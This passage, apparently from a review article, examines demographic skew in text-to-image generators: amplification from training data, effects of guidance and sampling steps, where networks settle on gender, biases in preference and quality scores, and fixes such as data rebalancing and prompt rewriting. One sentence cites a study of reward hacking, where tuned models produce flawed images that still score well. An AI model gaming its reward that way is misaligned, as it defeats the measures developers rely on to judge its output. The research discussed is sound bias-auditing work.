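The results for programmers, engineers and nurses fit the usual idea of amplification, in which generation strengthens a skew already in the data. For surgeons, three of the four prompts reversed the skew, producing a large majority of women although women were a minority in the data.

On average, the output was 12.6 percentage points further from an even gender split than the training images, excluding occupations whose majority gender changed between the two. Five occupations, including dentist and supervisor, switched majority gender for every prompt, and the paper has no explanation for this.

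Much of the 12.6 points came from a mismatch between captions and prompts. About 60% of the sampled captions indicated the person's gender with a word such as "female", a pronoun or a name, but none of the prompts did. Caption writers seem to mention gender more often when it is unexpected. Seshadri and colleagues found such words in 68% of the captions for female mechanics and 30% of those for male mechanics.

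Women were about 18% of the mechanics in the training sample. Excluding captions that state gender would leave about 28 women and 288 men, or 9% women. A prompt for a "mechanic" that doesn't specify gender resembles these remaining captions, so 9% is a fairer benchmark than 18%. Three of the four prompts still produced 2% women or fewer, but the one with "at work" produced 35%.

The researchers also tried using the 500 captions closest in wording to the prompts. A random caption containing "president" might describe the head of a company, but the model usually drew a national leader, and the images with the closest captions usually showed one too. The table shows how each change affected the apparent amplification, in percentage points.

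| Training images used for comparison | Average of four prompts | "Face" prompt | "Portrait" prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any caption naming the job | 12.6 | 10.2 | 17.6 |
| Captions that don't state gender | 8.7 | 6.5 | 13.6 |
| Captions closest to the prompts | 6.8 | 3.6 | 12.6 |
| Both restrictions | 4.4 | 1.1 | 8.7 |

Together, the two restrictions removed about two-thirds of the apparent amplification. Results were similar for Stable Diffusion 1.5, where amplification fell from 12.1 to 3.6 points. The remaining amplification was too small to distinguish from zero for the "face" and "smiling" prompts, but it was statistically significant for "portrait" and "at work".

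In a final test, the team used the training captions as prompts, and average amplification fell to 0.7 points. Many of those captions state the person's gender, and the model followed them 98% of the time, so a close match to the training data was almost guaranteed. With captions that did not state gender, amplification was still small, at 2.1 points.

Some of the skew remains unexplained, especially for portraits. One possible source is the CLIP text encoder, which OpenAI trained on private data. The language model used to find the closest captions may also reflect stereotypes. If it tended to select captions attached to more stereotyped pictures, it would have made amplification look smaller than it was.

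These results weaken the claim that the generator exaggerates what it learned, but someone who types "an engineer" still gets images that are just as skewed. They also don't show how the output compares with real life. According to *Newer Is Not Fairer*, women's share of the images averaged 27 percentage points below their share of the US workforce in Stable Diffusion 1.5, 31 in Stable Diffusion XL and 20 in Stable Diffusion 3 Medium. For example, women are 48% of US scientists but were 1% to 18% of the scientists in the images.

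Part of that shortage was already in the data, since women were 33% of the scientists in the LAION sample. The workforce comparison therefore measures the combined effect of the data and the model. The result can also differ between models. In their audit of everyday activities and jobs, Girrbach and colleagues found that Flux models exaggerated the female majority in mostly female jobs more often than they reduced it, while Stable Diffusion models did the reverse.

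### How guidance changes the odds

Guidance can change the mix of people even if the model has learned its data perfectly. The usual method, from *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance* (2022), combines the network's noise estimates for the prompt c and for an empty prompt ∅:

guided estimate = ε_θ(x_t, t, c) + w × [ε_θ(x_t, t, c) − ε_θ(x_t, t, ∅)]

With w = 0, the prompt has only its ordinary effect. A larger w pushes the image further towards whatever distinguishes the prompt from images in general. In theory, this should change the probability of each image x to:

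p_w(x | c) ∝ p(x) × p(c | x)^(1 + w)

Here p(x) is how common the image is overall, and p(c | x) is how likely the prompt is to describe it. *Perception-Alignment Tradeoff in CFG Based Sampling* (2026) uses an equivalent formula.

Suppose that 80% of the surgeons in the data are men, and that men and women are equally common overall. A picture of a man is then four times as likely as a picture of a woman to show a surgeon. With w = 1, the formula squares that likelihood, so the odds that a surgeon is a man rise from 4:1 to 16:1, and men's share of surgeons rises from 80% to 94%.

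The result also depends on whom the model draws when the prompt is empty, because guidance pushes away from that mix:

guided odds = odds with the prompt × (odds with the prompt / odds with an empty prompt)^w

The table applies this to the same surgeons, again with w = 1.

| Men when the prompt is empty | Men among surgeons before guidance | Men among surgeons after guidance |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 80% | 96% |
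| 50% | 80% | 94% |
| 80% | 80% | 80% |
| 90% | 80% | 64% |

Guidance can therefore reduce a skew if the model's images for an empty prompt are even more skewed in the same direction.

The calculation is idealised because it assumes that every picture of a male surgeon matches the prompt equally well, and it greatly overstates the effect of guidance at the settings people use. Many tools report guidance as 1 + w, and Stable Diffusion 1.5 defaults to 7.5 on that scale. At that setting, with equal numbers of men and women in the population, the formula would turn a job that is 60% male into one that is 95% male. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Stay Fair! Ensuring Group Fairness in Diffusion Models Across Guidance Scales*, used this model to generate images of 33 occupations at five guidance settings. Even at each occupation's most skewed setting, the split averaged only about 82 to 18.

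Bradley and Nakkiran (2024), in *Classifier-Free Guidance is a Predictor-Corrector*, proved that two standard samplers, the procedures that turn noise into an image, do not produce the distribution given by the guidance formula. They describe guidance as alternating between removing noise and sharpening the image. Pfrommer, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Mode Collapse in Diffusion Models under Classifier-Free Guidance*, solved a simplified model exactly and found that guidance exaggerates distinctive features and also draws images towards the one that would result from starting with zero noise. The second effect is limited, so the images become less varied but not identical. Tests on large image models showed both effects, but did not examine gender or race.

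The odds formula's main prediction, that the empty prompt affects the direction of the change, has held up better. Kim and colleagues tested it on Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX.2, a recent open model, with four prompts for each of 25 occupations. They counted how often stronger guidance increased the share of images showing the gender that holds most US jobs in that occupation.

| Model | Mostly male jobs | Mostly female jobs |
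|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3 | 75% | 71% |
| FLUX.2 | 96% | 40% |

To the researchers' surprise, both models seemed to favour women when the prompt was empty, which would make guidance push towards men. In FLUX.2, guidance tended to raise women's share only in jobs where women already made up more than about 63% of the images. When the team shifted the empty prompt towards men, this threshold moved to 50%, which is good evidence that the empty prompt was responsible for the higher threshold.

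Kim and colleagues suggest that the female lean may come from an attempt to balance the training data or process. If so, the attempt had the opposite effect at the guidance settings people normally use. Neither model's training data is public, so their explanation is a guess.

The same paper tested guidance on a small model trained on red and green digits, where the share of red ranged from 20% to 80% depending on the digit. Without guidance, the output was within two percentage points of the data, and the gap grew as guidance increased. About two-thirds of the change happened between the two lowest settings, so a test that starts at a moderate setting can miss most of the effect.

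In Stable Diffusion 3, increasing guidance sometimes raised the majority racial group's share of images and sometimes lowered it. White people, for example, became less common among singers. Between the two guidance settings that differed most, the mix of four racial groups changed by an average of 20 points, measured by total variation distance.

Seshadri and colleagues found low amplification when they used training captions as prompts, presumably with ordinary guidance. This is compatible with guidance strengthening the skew, because detailed captions often hint at gender through clothing or activity. If 80% of the captions for a job suggest a man and 20% suggest a woman, guidance can make each picture more stereotyped and still leave the overall split at 80 to 20. But when a bare prompt is repeated 500 times, guidance pushes every picture in the same direction.

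### The number of steps and added noise

Guidance is one of the settings that affect the mix. *How I Met Your Bias* (Roos, Iakovleva and colleagues, 2026) tests the effect of guidance, the number of steps from noise to image, and the amount of fresh noise added along the way, while keeping the trained models fixed. The researchers began with small models trained on datasets with a known skew. In one dataset, each handwritten digit usually has its own background colour. In another, 95% of the young faces are female and 95% of the old faces are male. The researchers measured how often the output followed these patterns.

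The output followed the patterns less often than the training data did when guidance was weak, and more often when it was strong. Among the coloured digits, the digit 9 was an exception. Its background was usually grey, which is also the average of all the colours in the dataset. Strong guidance pushes images away from the average, so the grey backgrounds disappeared and the association between 9 and grey weakened.

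More steps also strengthened the skew. In one test with digits, changing only the number of steps raised the share of digits that followed the pattern from 46% to 74%. The paper gives conflicting descriptions of the training data for this test, so it's unclear whether 74% is higher or lower than the share in the data. The digits looked about equally good at nearly every setting.

Roos and colleagues then tested Stable Diffusion 2.1 with the prompt "A portrait photo of a lawyer", using between 6 and 250 steps. As the number of steps increased, men's share rose from 94.9% to 98.7%, so women went from about one lawyer in 20 to one in 77. With at least 670 images at each setting, this change is unlikely to be due to chance. Image quality, as measured by a reward model, soon stopped improving, but men's share kept rising. A user could therefore get slightly more women by using fewer steps, with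 little loss of quality, though nearly all the lawyers would still be men.

This test does not establish that generation amplified the skew, because the team did not measure the share of male lawyers in the training data. They also did not vary guidance in Stable Diffusion, so their evidence on guidance comes only from the small models.

Adding more fresh noise strengthened the skew in the small models, although the researchers had expected it to help rare kinds of image appear. It had no clear effect at the very start, before an image's main features had formed, or at the very end, when only details remained. One explanation they offer is that noise can knock an image off its current path, and that most of the paths it could land on lead to the common result.

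That explanation is untested, and it may not apply to larger models. The number of steps affected the small models only when the sampler added fresh noise, but it affected Stable Diffusion even when the sampler added none.

### Where the model settles on a gender

The skew could enter through the text encoder or through the network that removes the noise. In *Stable Diffusion Exposed*, Wu, Nakashima and Garcia (2024) looked for the source using sets of three prompts that were identical except for the word "person", "woman" or "man". They generated all three images from the same starting noise and compared them at each stage. A score of 1 meant that two representations pointed in the same direction.

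| Stage | Model | "Person" and "woman" | "Person" and "man" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text encoder | Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 0.909 | 0.931 |
| Text encoder | Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 0.980 | 0.982 |
| After noise removal | Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 0.770 | 0.798 |
| After noise removal | Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 0.755 | 0.782 |

The neutral prompt was closer to the masculine prompt than to the feminine one at both stages and in the finished images. *Revealing Gender Bias from Prompt to Image in Stable Diffusion* (2025), a longer version of the study, concludes that the bias begins in the text encoder. It also finds that the objects in images of a "person" are more like those in images of a "man" than those in images of a "woman", so the bias extends beyond faces.

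The encoder is probably only part of the cause. In Stable Diffusion 2.1, the encoder's two scores differ by 0.002, but the gap is 0.027 after noise removal. The two stages use different kinds of representation, so the gaps are not strictly comparable. Similarity scores also can't show whether correcting the encoder would change the images.

The network's cross-attention layers bring in information from the prompt. *BiasMap* (2025) examined these layers and found that the word "nurse" and words for gender acted on overlapping areas of the image, even when the prompt did not mention gender. The paper treats this as evidence of hidden bias, but we would expect some overlap even in a model without stereotypes, because both kinds of word describe a person.

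In *Attention, May I Have Your Decision?*, Zaleska, Popek and colleagues (2026) looked for the network layers where gender is clearest when the prompt doesn't state it. They generated images from prompts such as "a photo of a person", recorded the network's activity, and trained a simple classifier for each layer to predict the gender of the person in the finished image. Self-attention layers gave better predictions than cross-attention layers, especially near the middle of the network. This makes sense because the network has to fill in the missing gender from the developing image and its training.

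A layer can contain information about gender without affecting the gender of the people in the images, so the team also altered activity in two to four of the self-attention layers of Stable Diffusion 1.5. For gender, a score for distance from the target mix fell from 0.564 to 0.087, roughly a change from 90–10 to 56–44 if the target was an even split. For race, the score fell from 0.558 to 0.266. Altering these layers can therefore change who appears, but that doesn't prove that the skew starts there. Retraining selected layers lowered the gender score only to 0.535.

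Other interventions near the middle of the network also work. *Dissecting and Mitigating Diffusion Bias via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) uses sparse autoencoders to find features linked to gender, age and race in the middle block of Stable Diffusion, then adjusts them. In Zaleska and colleagues' comparison, this method scored better on gender (0.046) but worse on race (0.401).

Newer generators often use transformers, which have a different structure. *FairFlow* (2026) looks for the source of stereotypes in these models with causal tracing, which swaps internal activity between runs to see which layers change the result. It identifies a small set of layers, which it calls "semantic binding hubs", where the model connects words with visual features. Stereotypes may therefore depend on a limited part of the network in newer models too.

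The number of layers in a model may also affect bias. Roos and colleagues cite a 2025 paper by Hakemi, Akhtar and colleagues titled *Deeper Diffusion Models Amplify Bias*. In the audit of everyday activities and jobs, though, larger models were not clearly more or less biased than smaller ones. The two findings can both be true because depth and size differ.

### What a model's "amount of bias" can mean

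Men can make up 95% or 99% of the generated lawyers depending on the number of denoising steps, so the figure depends on this setting as well as on the model. To find out what a model has learned, Roos and colleagues suggest using a very large number of steps, because this follows the equations for removing noise most exactly.

That is a sensible choice for tracing a skew back to the training data if guidance is off and the prompts resemble the captions. It is less useful for assessing harm, because people mostly see images made with guidance, fewer steps and short prompts. An auditor concerned with harm should use the default settings, even if they make the model look more biased than its data.

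Kim and colleagues separate the two questions by dividing the total bias into two parts:

total bias = (output − output at a reference setting) + (output at the reference setting − target)

The first part is the effect of guidance, and the second is the model's bias. Their sizes still depend on the reference setting. The second part reflects what the model learned if the reference is generation with guidance off, but it already includes some of the effect of guidance if the reference is the default setting.

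Testing a model at only one guidance setting can also make it seem more reliable than it is. Kim and colleagues tested a version of Stable Diffusion 1.5 that other researchers had retrained to balance men and women. At the default setting, its images were on average 13.7 points from an even split. But across the five settings, the share of women in images of a typical occupation varied by 19.3 points.

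A better audit would report each model's result at its default setting, along with the range of results across commonly used settings. Using the same guidance number for every model would not make comparisons fair, because the defaults differ, from 7.5 for Stable Diffusion 1.5 to 4.0 for FLUX.2. Auditors can test a range of settings on open models, but closed commercial models often don't let them change the guidance or the number of steps.

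## How quality and preference scores favour some people over others

Developers use the automatic scores introduced earlier to compare models, choose among candidate images and tune models. A score that slightly favours pictures of one group can affect all three, but tuning has the widest effect because it changes every image the model makes afterwards.

### What the scores compute

Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), introduced in *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule* (2017), compares a set of generated pictures with a set of real ones. An object-recognition network converts each picture into a list of numbers. FID then compares the two sets of lists:

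FID = ‖m − m_r‖² + Tr(C + C_r − 2(C C_r)^½)

Here m is the average list for the generated pictures and C describes how the numbers in the lists vary together, while m_r and C_r are the same quantities for the real pictures. A lower score is better.

A model can lower its FID by matching the real pictures in any respect, including who is in them. Suppose the network produced a single number, 1 for a man and 0 for a woman, and two-thirds of the people in the real pictures were men. A model that drew two-thirds men would score 0, while one that drew equally good pictures with an even split would score about 0.03, which is worse. The real network produces many numbers, and gender affects only some of them, so the penalty may be small compared with the effect of blur or odd backgrounds.

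Developers often calculate FID against COCO's labelled photographs. For *Understanding and Evaluating Racial Biases in Image Captioning*, Zhao, Wang and Russakovsky (2021) had crowd workers label 28,315 people in COCO's validation images. Men were twice as common as women, and lighter-skinned people were 7.5 times as common as darker-skinned people. The usual test takes its prompts from COCO's captions, which often state a person's sex but almost never their race. About 88% of the people with a clear skin-colour label had lighter skin, so a model that drew everyone with lighter skin would match the reference better on skin colour than one that drew an even mix.

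Choi, Grover and colleagues (2019), in *Fair Generative Modeling via Weak Supervision*, warned that FID can favour models that reproduce or amplify the bias in their data. They instead calculated FID against a reference set with equal numbers of men and women, and *Balancing Act* (2024) also uses a balanced reference set. Without one, FID is hard to interpret when researchers change who appears in the images. The method in *Training-Free Debiasing of Diffusion Models via CLIP-Guided Denoising Optimization* (2026) cut a gender-bias score for Stable Diffusion 2.1 from 0.73 to 0.19, but FID (lower is better) rose from 275 to 304. The images may have become worse, or they may have shown more people from groups that were rare in the reference set.

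CLIPScore needs no real pictures. It rises as the angle shrinks between the lists of numbers CLIP produces for the image and the prompt. VQAScore, a newer alternative, is the probability that a question-answering model answers "Yes" when asked whether the image shows what the prompt describes. Neither formula includes gender or race, but if CLIP places "doctor" closer to pictures of men, an image of a man will get a higher CLIPScore for that prompt than an equally convincing image of a woman.

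Human-preference scores such as PickScore, ImageReward and the HPS series come from models trained on people's choices between generated images. A common training rule turns the scores s of two images into a probability:

P(a rater prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(s_B − s_A))

Training adjusts the scores until these probabilities fit the choices people made. The raters' instructions varied. *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards* (Mannering, Huang and Prügel-Bennett, 2026) reports that PickScore's raters clicked the image they preferred, while HPS's raters considered personal taste, quality and match to the prompt. ImageReward's raters judged match to the prompt, fidelity and harmlessness.

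CLIPScore, VQAScore and the preference scores all rate one image at a time, so they don't measure whether a model leaves groups of people out across many images. A model that drew only white men could therefore do very well on any of them.

### Quality against variety

*Consistency-diversity-realism Pareto fronts of conditional image generative models* (2024) compares several generations of image models at a range of settings. The newer models made pictures that were more realistic and followed the prompt more closely but varied much less. Results also differed markedly between regions of the world. On a geographically diverse dataset, the first latent diffusion models tended to do better than newer ones, even on realism.

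Tuning on a single-image score gives one reason for the loss of variety. Developers often add a penalty for moving too far from the original model. In theory, the best a model can then do is to change the probability of each image x to:

p_new(x) ∝ p_old(x) × exp(r(x) / β)

Here r(x) is the score and β is the strength of the penalty. Suppose a model initially draws men and women equally often, and its pictures of women score 0.1 higher than otherwise similar pictures of men. Women's share rises to 73% if β is 0.1 and to 99% if β is 0.02. A small preference can therefore produce a large skew if the penalty is weak. *DiverseGRPO* (2025) describes the extreme case, in which the model makes only the highest-scoring kind of picture.

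*Beyond the Dirac Delta* (2026) measures this trade-off in Stable Diffusion 1.5 by recording PickScore and variety at intervals during tuning. Its results suggest that the tuning method causes part of the loss of variety. When the researchers left out images with extreme scores, they kept 9% to 31% more variety at the same PickScore. In *It's Never Too Late* (2026), Harrington, Koepke and colleagues recovered variety from finished models by adjusting only the starting noise, without making the pictures less realistic. *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (2026) finds that using several scores at once only partly stops tuned models from making flawed pictures that score well.

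A general measure of variety does not show which people stop appearing in the images. *Diffusion Fine-Tuning via Reparameterized Policy Gradient of the Soft Q-Function* (2025), for example, measures how different the images look overall, which also depends on pose and background. A score can track who appears if it is calculated from several images together. *Multi-Axis Max@K Reinforcement Learning for Representative Diversity in Text-to-Image Generation* (2026) tunes Stable Diffusion 3.5 to show a wider mix of people. Software labelled 11 of 16 generated structural engineers as white before tuning and 1 of 16 afterwards.

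### Attractive faces

Mannering and colleagues tested whether raters confuse image quality with the attractiveness of the person shown. They showed 47 people sets of four faces and told them that all were AI-generated, although half were real photographs. Some participants ranked the faces by image quality and others by aesthetic preference. The analysis compared only the two real photographs in each set, so neither had the flaws of a generated image.

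Both groups tended to rank a face higher if they found it more attractive. The effect was weaker, but still present, among people asked about quality. Participants rated attractiveness after ranking the faces, so their rankings may have influenced some of these ratings.

The team then used software to exaggerate or reduce 40 features, one at a time, in 100 photographs, and scored the 16,000 resulting images. The table shows how strongly each score rose or fell with the edits, on a scale from −1 to 1.

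| Preference score | "Attractive" | Other strong correlations |
|---|---|---|
| HPSv2.1 | 0.68 | "Chubby" −0.58, "oval face" 0.49 |
| PickScore | 0.64 | "Young" 0.56, "oval face" 0.55 |
| HPSv3 | 0.52 | "Oval face" 0.47, "chubby" −0.45 |
| MPS | 0.49 | "Pointy nose" 0.49, "chubby" −0.46 |
| ImageReward | 0.30 | "Narrow eyes" −0.39, "wearing necklace" −0.34 |

An edit meant to change one feature can alter others, so the exact values are uncertain. But HPSv3 also gave higher scores to more attractive people in unedited photographs, with a correlation of 0.35 in each of two collections. ImageReward's scores had the weakest link with attractiveness, perhaps because its raters' instructions covered personal taste least.

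This preference can override the prompt. Mannering and colleagues prompted the model PixArt-α with "a photo of an unattractive face", then adjusted each image to raise its HPSv2.1 score. Average attractiveness, rated by software from 0 to 1, rose from 0.15 to 0.87. A score that rewards young, slim and attractive faces would presumably also penalise a realistic picture of someone old, ill or exhausted. The healthy-looking cancer survivors described earlier would fit such a preference, though no evidence links them to a particular score.

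### What happens when a score steers the image

Abdel Magid and colleagues tested what several scores favour by letting each one reshape images. They used ReNO, a method that leaves the image model unchanged and searches for starting noise that leads to a higher-scoring picture:

ε* = argmax over ε of R(G(ε, p), p)

Here ε is the noise, p the prompt, G the image model and R the score. The search takes 100 small steps, each in the direction that raises the score fastest:

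ε_next = ε + η∇[K(ε) + λR(G(ε, p), p)]

The term K keeps the noise similar to ordinary random noise, η sets the step size, and λ sets the score's weight. The team ran the search on three models that make an image in a single step.

One test used prompts for full-body images that stated a person's gender and often their race and activity, such as "riding a bike". Software checked whether each image had become sexual. Optimising for PickScore raised the rate of sexualised images by an average of 19 percentage points for women and 7 for men. PickScore with a version of PixArt-α had the largest increase of any combination of score and image model, at 25 points.

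The audits of safety filters showed that detectors of sexual content can be too quick to flag women, which could exaggerate the gap. But the team also measured how much of each visible body, excluding the face, was bare skin. That share rose 2.3 times as much for women as for men, which supports the finding without relying on the detector.

A second test used prompts that named one of 15 occupations but no race or gender. The team searched for starting noise that produced a person from a chosen group, such as a Black woman for "doctor", then raised the score and checked whether the person changed. With HPS, 89.2% of non-white people became white, compared with 76.1% with ImageReward and 36.2% with CLIP. People who were white at the start nearly always stayed white. More than 39% of the women became men with ImageReward, and more than 26% did with CLIP.

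These percentages may not measure the scores' racial preferences alone. The team labelled race by using CLIP to find which group of real portraits each image most resembled, and HPS is a retrained version of CLIP. Raising the HPS score might therefore change how CLIP classifies a face more than how the face looks to a human viewer. This cannot easily explain the whole result, because optimising for CLIP itself had the smallest effect of the three, and ImageReward is built on a different model, BLIP.

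The starting noise is another possible cause. Noise that produces a Black woman from the word "doctor" may be unusual for a model that normally draws white doctors, so almost any change could return the picture to the default. The team's reverse test is evidence against this. When they lowered the scores, non-white people mostly kept their race, and with HPS and ImageReward more people from other groups became Black. The direction of the change therefore depended on whether the scores were raised or lowered. The model's default may still have made the shift towards white people larger.

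The results also come from one-step models, which may respond differently from slower ones, and from changing the noise rather than the model's weights, the internal numbers that tuning adjusts. Mannering and colleagues provide some evidence about changing the weights. They tuned a small face generator on PickScore and compared 1,000 pictures made from the same noise before and after. The faces became younger and more feminine, and many non-white faces became white.

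The effect on gender is less consistent, and its direction seems to depend on both the score and the prompt. In the occupation test, using ImageReward or CLIP often turned women into men in the images. When Mannering and colleagues used HPSv2.1 to adjust 300 portraits by PixArt-α, 61 men became women and 3 women became men.

### Scores for matched images

Abdel Magid and colleagues also scored existing images without changing them. They used three collections in which each set of pictures shows people of different races and genders in otherwise similar portraits or scenes. For each score and prompt, they fitted the equation:

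score = β₀ + β₁ × race + β₂ × gender + β₃ × (race × gender) + error

If a score measured only quality, and the pictures were equally good, β₁, β₂ and β₃ should all be close to zero, but many were not. On average, about 27 of the 30 largest gender gaps were for occupations. Scores were generally higher for the gender that holds most of the jobs in an occupation in the United States. However, men also scored higher for a substantial number of mostly female jobs, while women did not have the same advantage in mostly male ones.

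The link with employment probably comes from the images and captions used to train the scoring models. A plain portrait contains almost no evidence that someone is a nurse, so its score for "a photo of a nurse" depends on other features that the training data links to the word. The gaps were smaller in pictures that showed uniforms and workplaces, which is consistent with this explanation.

HPS and ImageReward ranked white people highest and Asian people lowest, even for unflattering prompts such as "a photo of a dishonest person". VQAScore came closer to stereotyping, ranking white people above Black people for flattering prompts and below them for unflattering ones. The unflattering words included "poor" and "powerless", so a developer who picked images with VQAScore might end up with more Black people in pictures of poverty. But the published ranking is an average over many words, so the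 result for "poor" alone could be different.

Some of the matched pictures differ in earrings, facial hair or background as well as race, and these differences could affect the scores. The rankings were similar across three collections, which makes it less likely that these differences fully explain the results but doesn't rule it out.

Some developers now use general vision-language models as judges instead. *MJ-Bench* (Chen, Du and colleagues, 2024) had a range of judges rate how likely the person in a picture was to have a given job or degree subject, varying the person's age, race and gender. CLIP gave nearly equal scores to only 57% of the pairs of pictures. Vision-language judges generally did better on bias, while the smaller scoring models did better than open vision-language models on image quality and match to the prompt. Equal scores are only weak evidence of fairness, because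 a judge that gave every picture the same score would get a perfect result.

### From human ratings to tuned models

In *From Preferences to Prejudice*, Cai, Qiu and colleagues (2025) traced gender preferences from human ratings of images to image reward models, and then to a tuned model that made videos rather than images.

They first looked at pairs in which raters had chosen between a man and a woman doing the same thing. They then had the image model FLUX draw men and women in 42 activities, such as baking, and scored the pictures. Finally, they tuned copies of one video model on different reward models. The table gives score gaps in standard deviations, and a positive gap favours men. The last column converts the published bias scores into percentages.

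| Reward model used for tuning | Preference in the human ratings | Score gap | Men in the videos |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 90% |
| HPSv2.0 | Men, in 18 of 26 activities | +0.60 | 96% |
| HPSv2.1 | Ratings not released | −0.10 | 61% |
| PickScore | Women, in 11 of 18 activities | −0.12 | 69% |

A gap of 0.60 would matter even without tuning. If the scores follow a bell curve, a system that used HPSv2.0 to choose between one picture of a man and one of a woman would pick the man's picture about two-thirds of the time.

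The direction of the preference is the same at every stage, but the first stage is weak evidence. A result of 11 activities out of 18 could easily be chance, and 18 out of 26 is not conclusive either. In a more direct test, Cai and colleagues made 2.94 million pairs of pictures showing the same activity and ethnicity but different genders. They trained one reward model to prefer the men and another to prefer the women. Tuning on the first raised men's share of the videos to 98%, and tuning on the second lowered it to 65%. The main difference between the two reward models was which gender the labels favoured, so this is good evidence that preferences in ratings can pass through a reward model into the output.

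The size of the effect is much harder to predict. HPSv2.1 favoured women only slightly, yet it reduced men's share more than the reward model trained to prefer women, which had a score gap of −0.74. T2V-Turbo, a published video model tuned partly on HPSv2.1, drew men more often than the model it was based on (92% versus 88%). It was also tuned on two other scores, which may have outweighed HPSv2.1's preference for women.

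Cai and colleagues found that white people received about 40% of raters' preferences in both sets of ratings. Whether this shows a preference for white people depends on how many of the available images showed them. The reward models did not clearly favour white people either. HPSv2.0 scored them lowest of seven groups in this study, but Abdel Magid and colleagues found that HPS ranked them highest. The two teams used different pictures and prompts, so which group HPS favours may depend heavily on the test.

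Tuning had little effect on the white majority in the videos. White people appeared in 89% of the videos of "a person" before tuning, 87% after HPSv2.0, 93% after HPSv2.1 and 88% after PickScore. These percentages are converted from the published race scores on the assumption that the equal share they are measured against leaves out groups that never appeared, because the scores don't add up otherwise. With 420 videos per model, none of these changes is clearly larger than chance. But Black or East Asian people appeared in 12 of the original model's videos and in none after tuning on either version of HPS.

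### Scores behind current models

In August 2026, Mannering and colleagues checked the documentation for all 18 open-weight models on the image leaderboard of LMArena, a website where users vote between two models' pictures. Ten models, including Qwen-Image and HunyuanImage 3.0, had gone through some form of preference tuning. Three had not, and the documentation for the other five, including the FLUX.2 models, was unclear. The ten tuned models may not have used PickScore or HPS, since a company can collect its own ratings, and those might have different biases.

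Preference scores cannot be the original source of the skew, because Stable Diffusion 1.4 produced strongly skewed images in 2022, before PickScore, ImageReward or HPS existed. OpenAI and Google have not disclosed which scores they use to tune closed models such as GPT Image 1.5 and Gemini Flash 2.5 Image, or whose ratings those scores were trained on, so the tests described here cannot establish whether a score contributed to Gemini's skew towards young white women.

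Public votes could influence a company even if it uses none of these scores. Mannering and colleagues used their participants' rankings to simulate a leaderboard contest between attractive generated faces and less attractive real ones. The generated faces finished about 124 points ahead, enough to win roughly two contests in three. When the real faces were more attractive, though by a smaller margin, they led by only 12 points. The researchers chose the faces to create these contrasts, so the simulation shows that a model could gain votes by drawing better-looking people, but not how much this affects real rankings.

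## What happens when developers intervene

Developers can test what one stage of an image system contributes by changing only that stage. If rebalancing the training data changes who appears in the images, the data matter. However, changing a stage can correct a skew that the stage did not cause. For example, adding "female" to a prompt will produce more women even if the shortage came from the training images.

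### Rebalancing the training data

The largest test of data balancing covered CLIP, not image generators. Alabdulmohsin, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *CLIP the Bias*, trained more than 150 versions of it. Their method gives each image–text pair a weight q, which sets its chance of staying in the training data. It looks for weights that meet two conditions for every group and occupation:

|E[q(s − π)]| ≤ ε₁ and |E[q(s − π)y]| ≤ ε₂

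Here s is 1 if the pair involves the group and 0 otherwise, y is the same for the occupation, π is the group's target share, E is the average over the dataset, and ε₁ and ε₂ are small tolerances. The left condition keeps the group's overall share near the target. The right condition does the same within each occupation, so women are as common among engineers as among nurses. Balancing discarded about 10% of the pairs.

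Some models switched between the original and the balanced data partway through training. A model's general preference for "man" or "woman" depended on the data it was trained on last, even if that was only the final 10% of training. Its associations between gender and occupations changed more slowly, and depended on how much of the training used balanced data, regardless of the order. A short round of extra training on balanced data might therefore correct a model's general preference for one gender but leave most of its occupational stereotypes in place.

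Balancing the data throughout a longer training run weakened the associations but did not remove them. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues showed the model a photograph of a man and one of a woman and had it pick the one with a given job. For the most skewed occupation, the gap between how often it chose each gender fell from 38.8 to 29.9 percentage points in one photo collection, from 38.2 to 33.7 in another, and from 28.4 to 20.5 in a third. A gap of 38.8 points means the model chose one gender about 69% of the time, compared with about 65% for a gap of 29.9. The researchers also balanced gender against related objects, such as computers and briefcases. Doing this had made the occupational associations worse in smaller tests, so leaving out the objects might have worked better.

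Balancing the data improved object recognition but made the models worse at matching photographs with captions, because it had removed a disproportionate number of pictures of people. With a newer type of model and better-filtered data, this loss disappeared, and the rate at which the model found a correct caption among its top five choices rose from 86.0% to 87.1%. However, the extra filter discarded pairs whose captions fitted poorly, and Hong and colleagues found that a filter of this kind removed pictures of women more often than pictures of men.

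Changing the training data also changes the images that generators produce. In *Mitigating stereotypical biases in text to image generative systems*, a Runway team trained its models further on synthetic images, using prompts that combined ethnicities, genders, professions and age groups. Pairing every profession with many kinds of people addresses which groups the models associate with each profession, as well as how often each group appears. The team reports that its fairness measure improved by 150% for skin tone and 97.7% for gender, but these percentages do not show how close the final images came to an even mix.

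*Finetuning Text-to-Image Diffusion Models for Fairness* (2023) trains the model directly towards a target demographic mix, without a new dataset. One part of the training error measures how far a set of generated images is from that mix. To protect image quality, two other parts penalise images that differ too much from the original model's and faces that do not resemble real ones. Guidance can still shift the balance after retraining, however, as Kim and colleagues found with a retrained version of Stable Diffusion 1.5.

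### Adding words to the prompt

Rewriting the prompt takes much less computing than retraining the model. In July 2022 OpenAI began to adjust DALL·E 2 whenever a prompt described a person, such as a "firefighter", without giving race or gender. *Reducing bias and improving safety in DALL·E 2* describes this only as a technique applied "at the system level". It reports that users were 12 times more likely to say the images included people of diverse backgrounds, but it doesn't give the share of users who said so before or after the change. That share could have risen from 1% to 12%, or from 8% to 96%.

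OpenAI published more about DALL·E 3 in 2023. ChatGPT expanded each vague request into a detailed prompt. In a trial, the people in the images were mostly white, young and female, and OpenAI then tuned ChatGPT's instructions to specify more diverse people. It also tested a second language model that rewrote the prompt again. The table gives scores for how well the results met OpenAI's own guidelines.

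| Second rewrite | Original instructions | Tuned instructions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60.8 | 64.0 |
| GPT-4 | 71.6 | 75.3 |
| GPT-3.5, trained for the task | 71.1 | 77.1 |

The second rewrite helped far more than the tuned instructions did, but OpenAI released the system without the second rewrite, to limit delay and complexity. The scores are useful only for comparison with each other and do not measure any group's share of the images.

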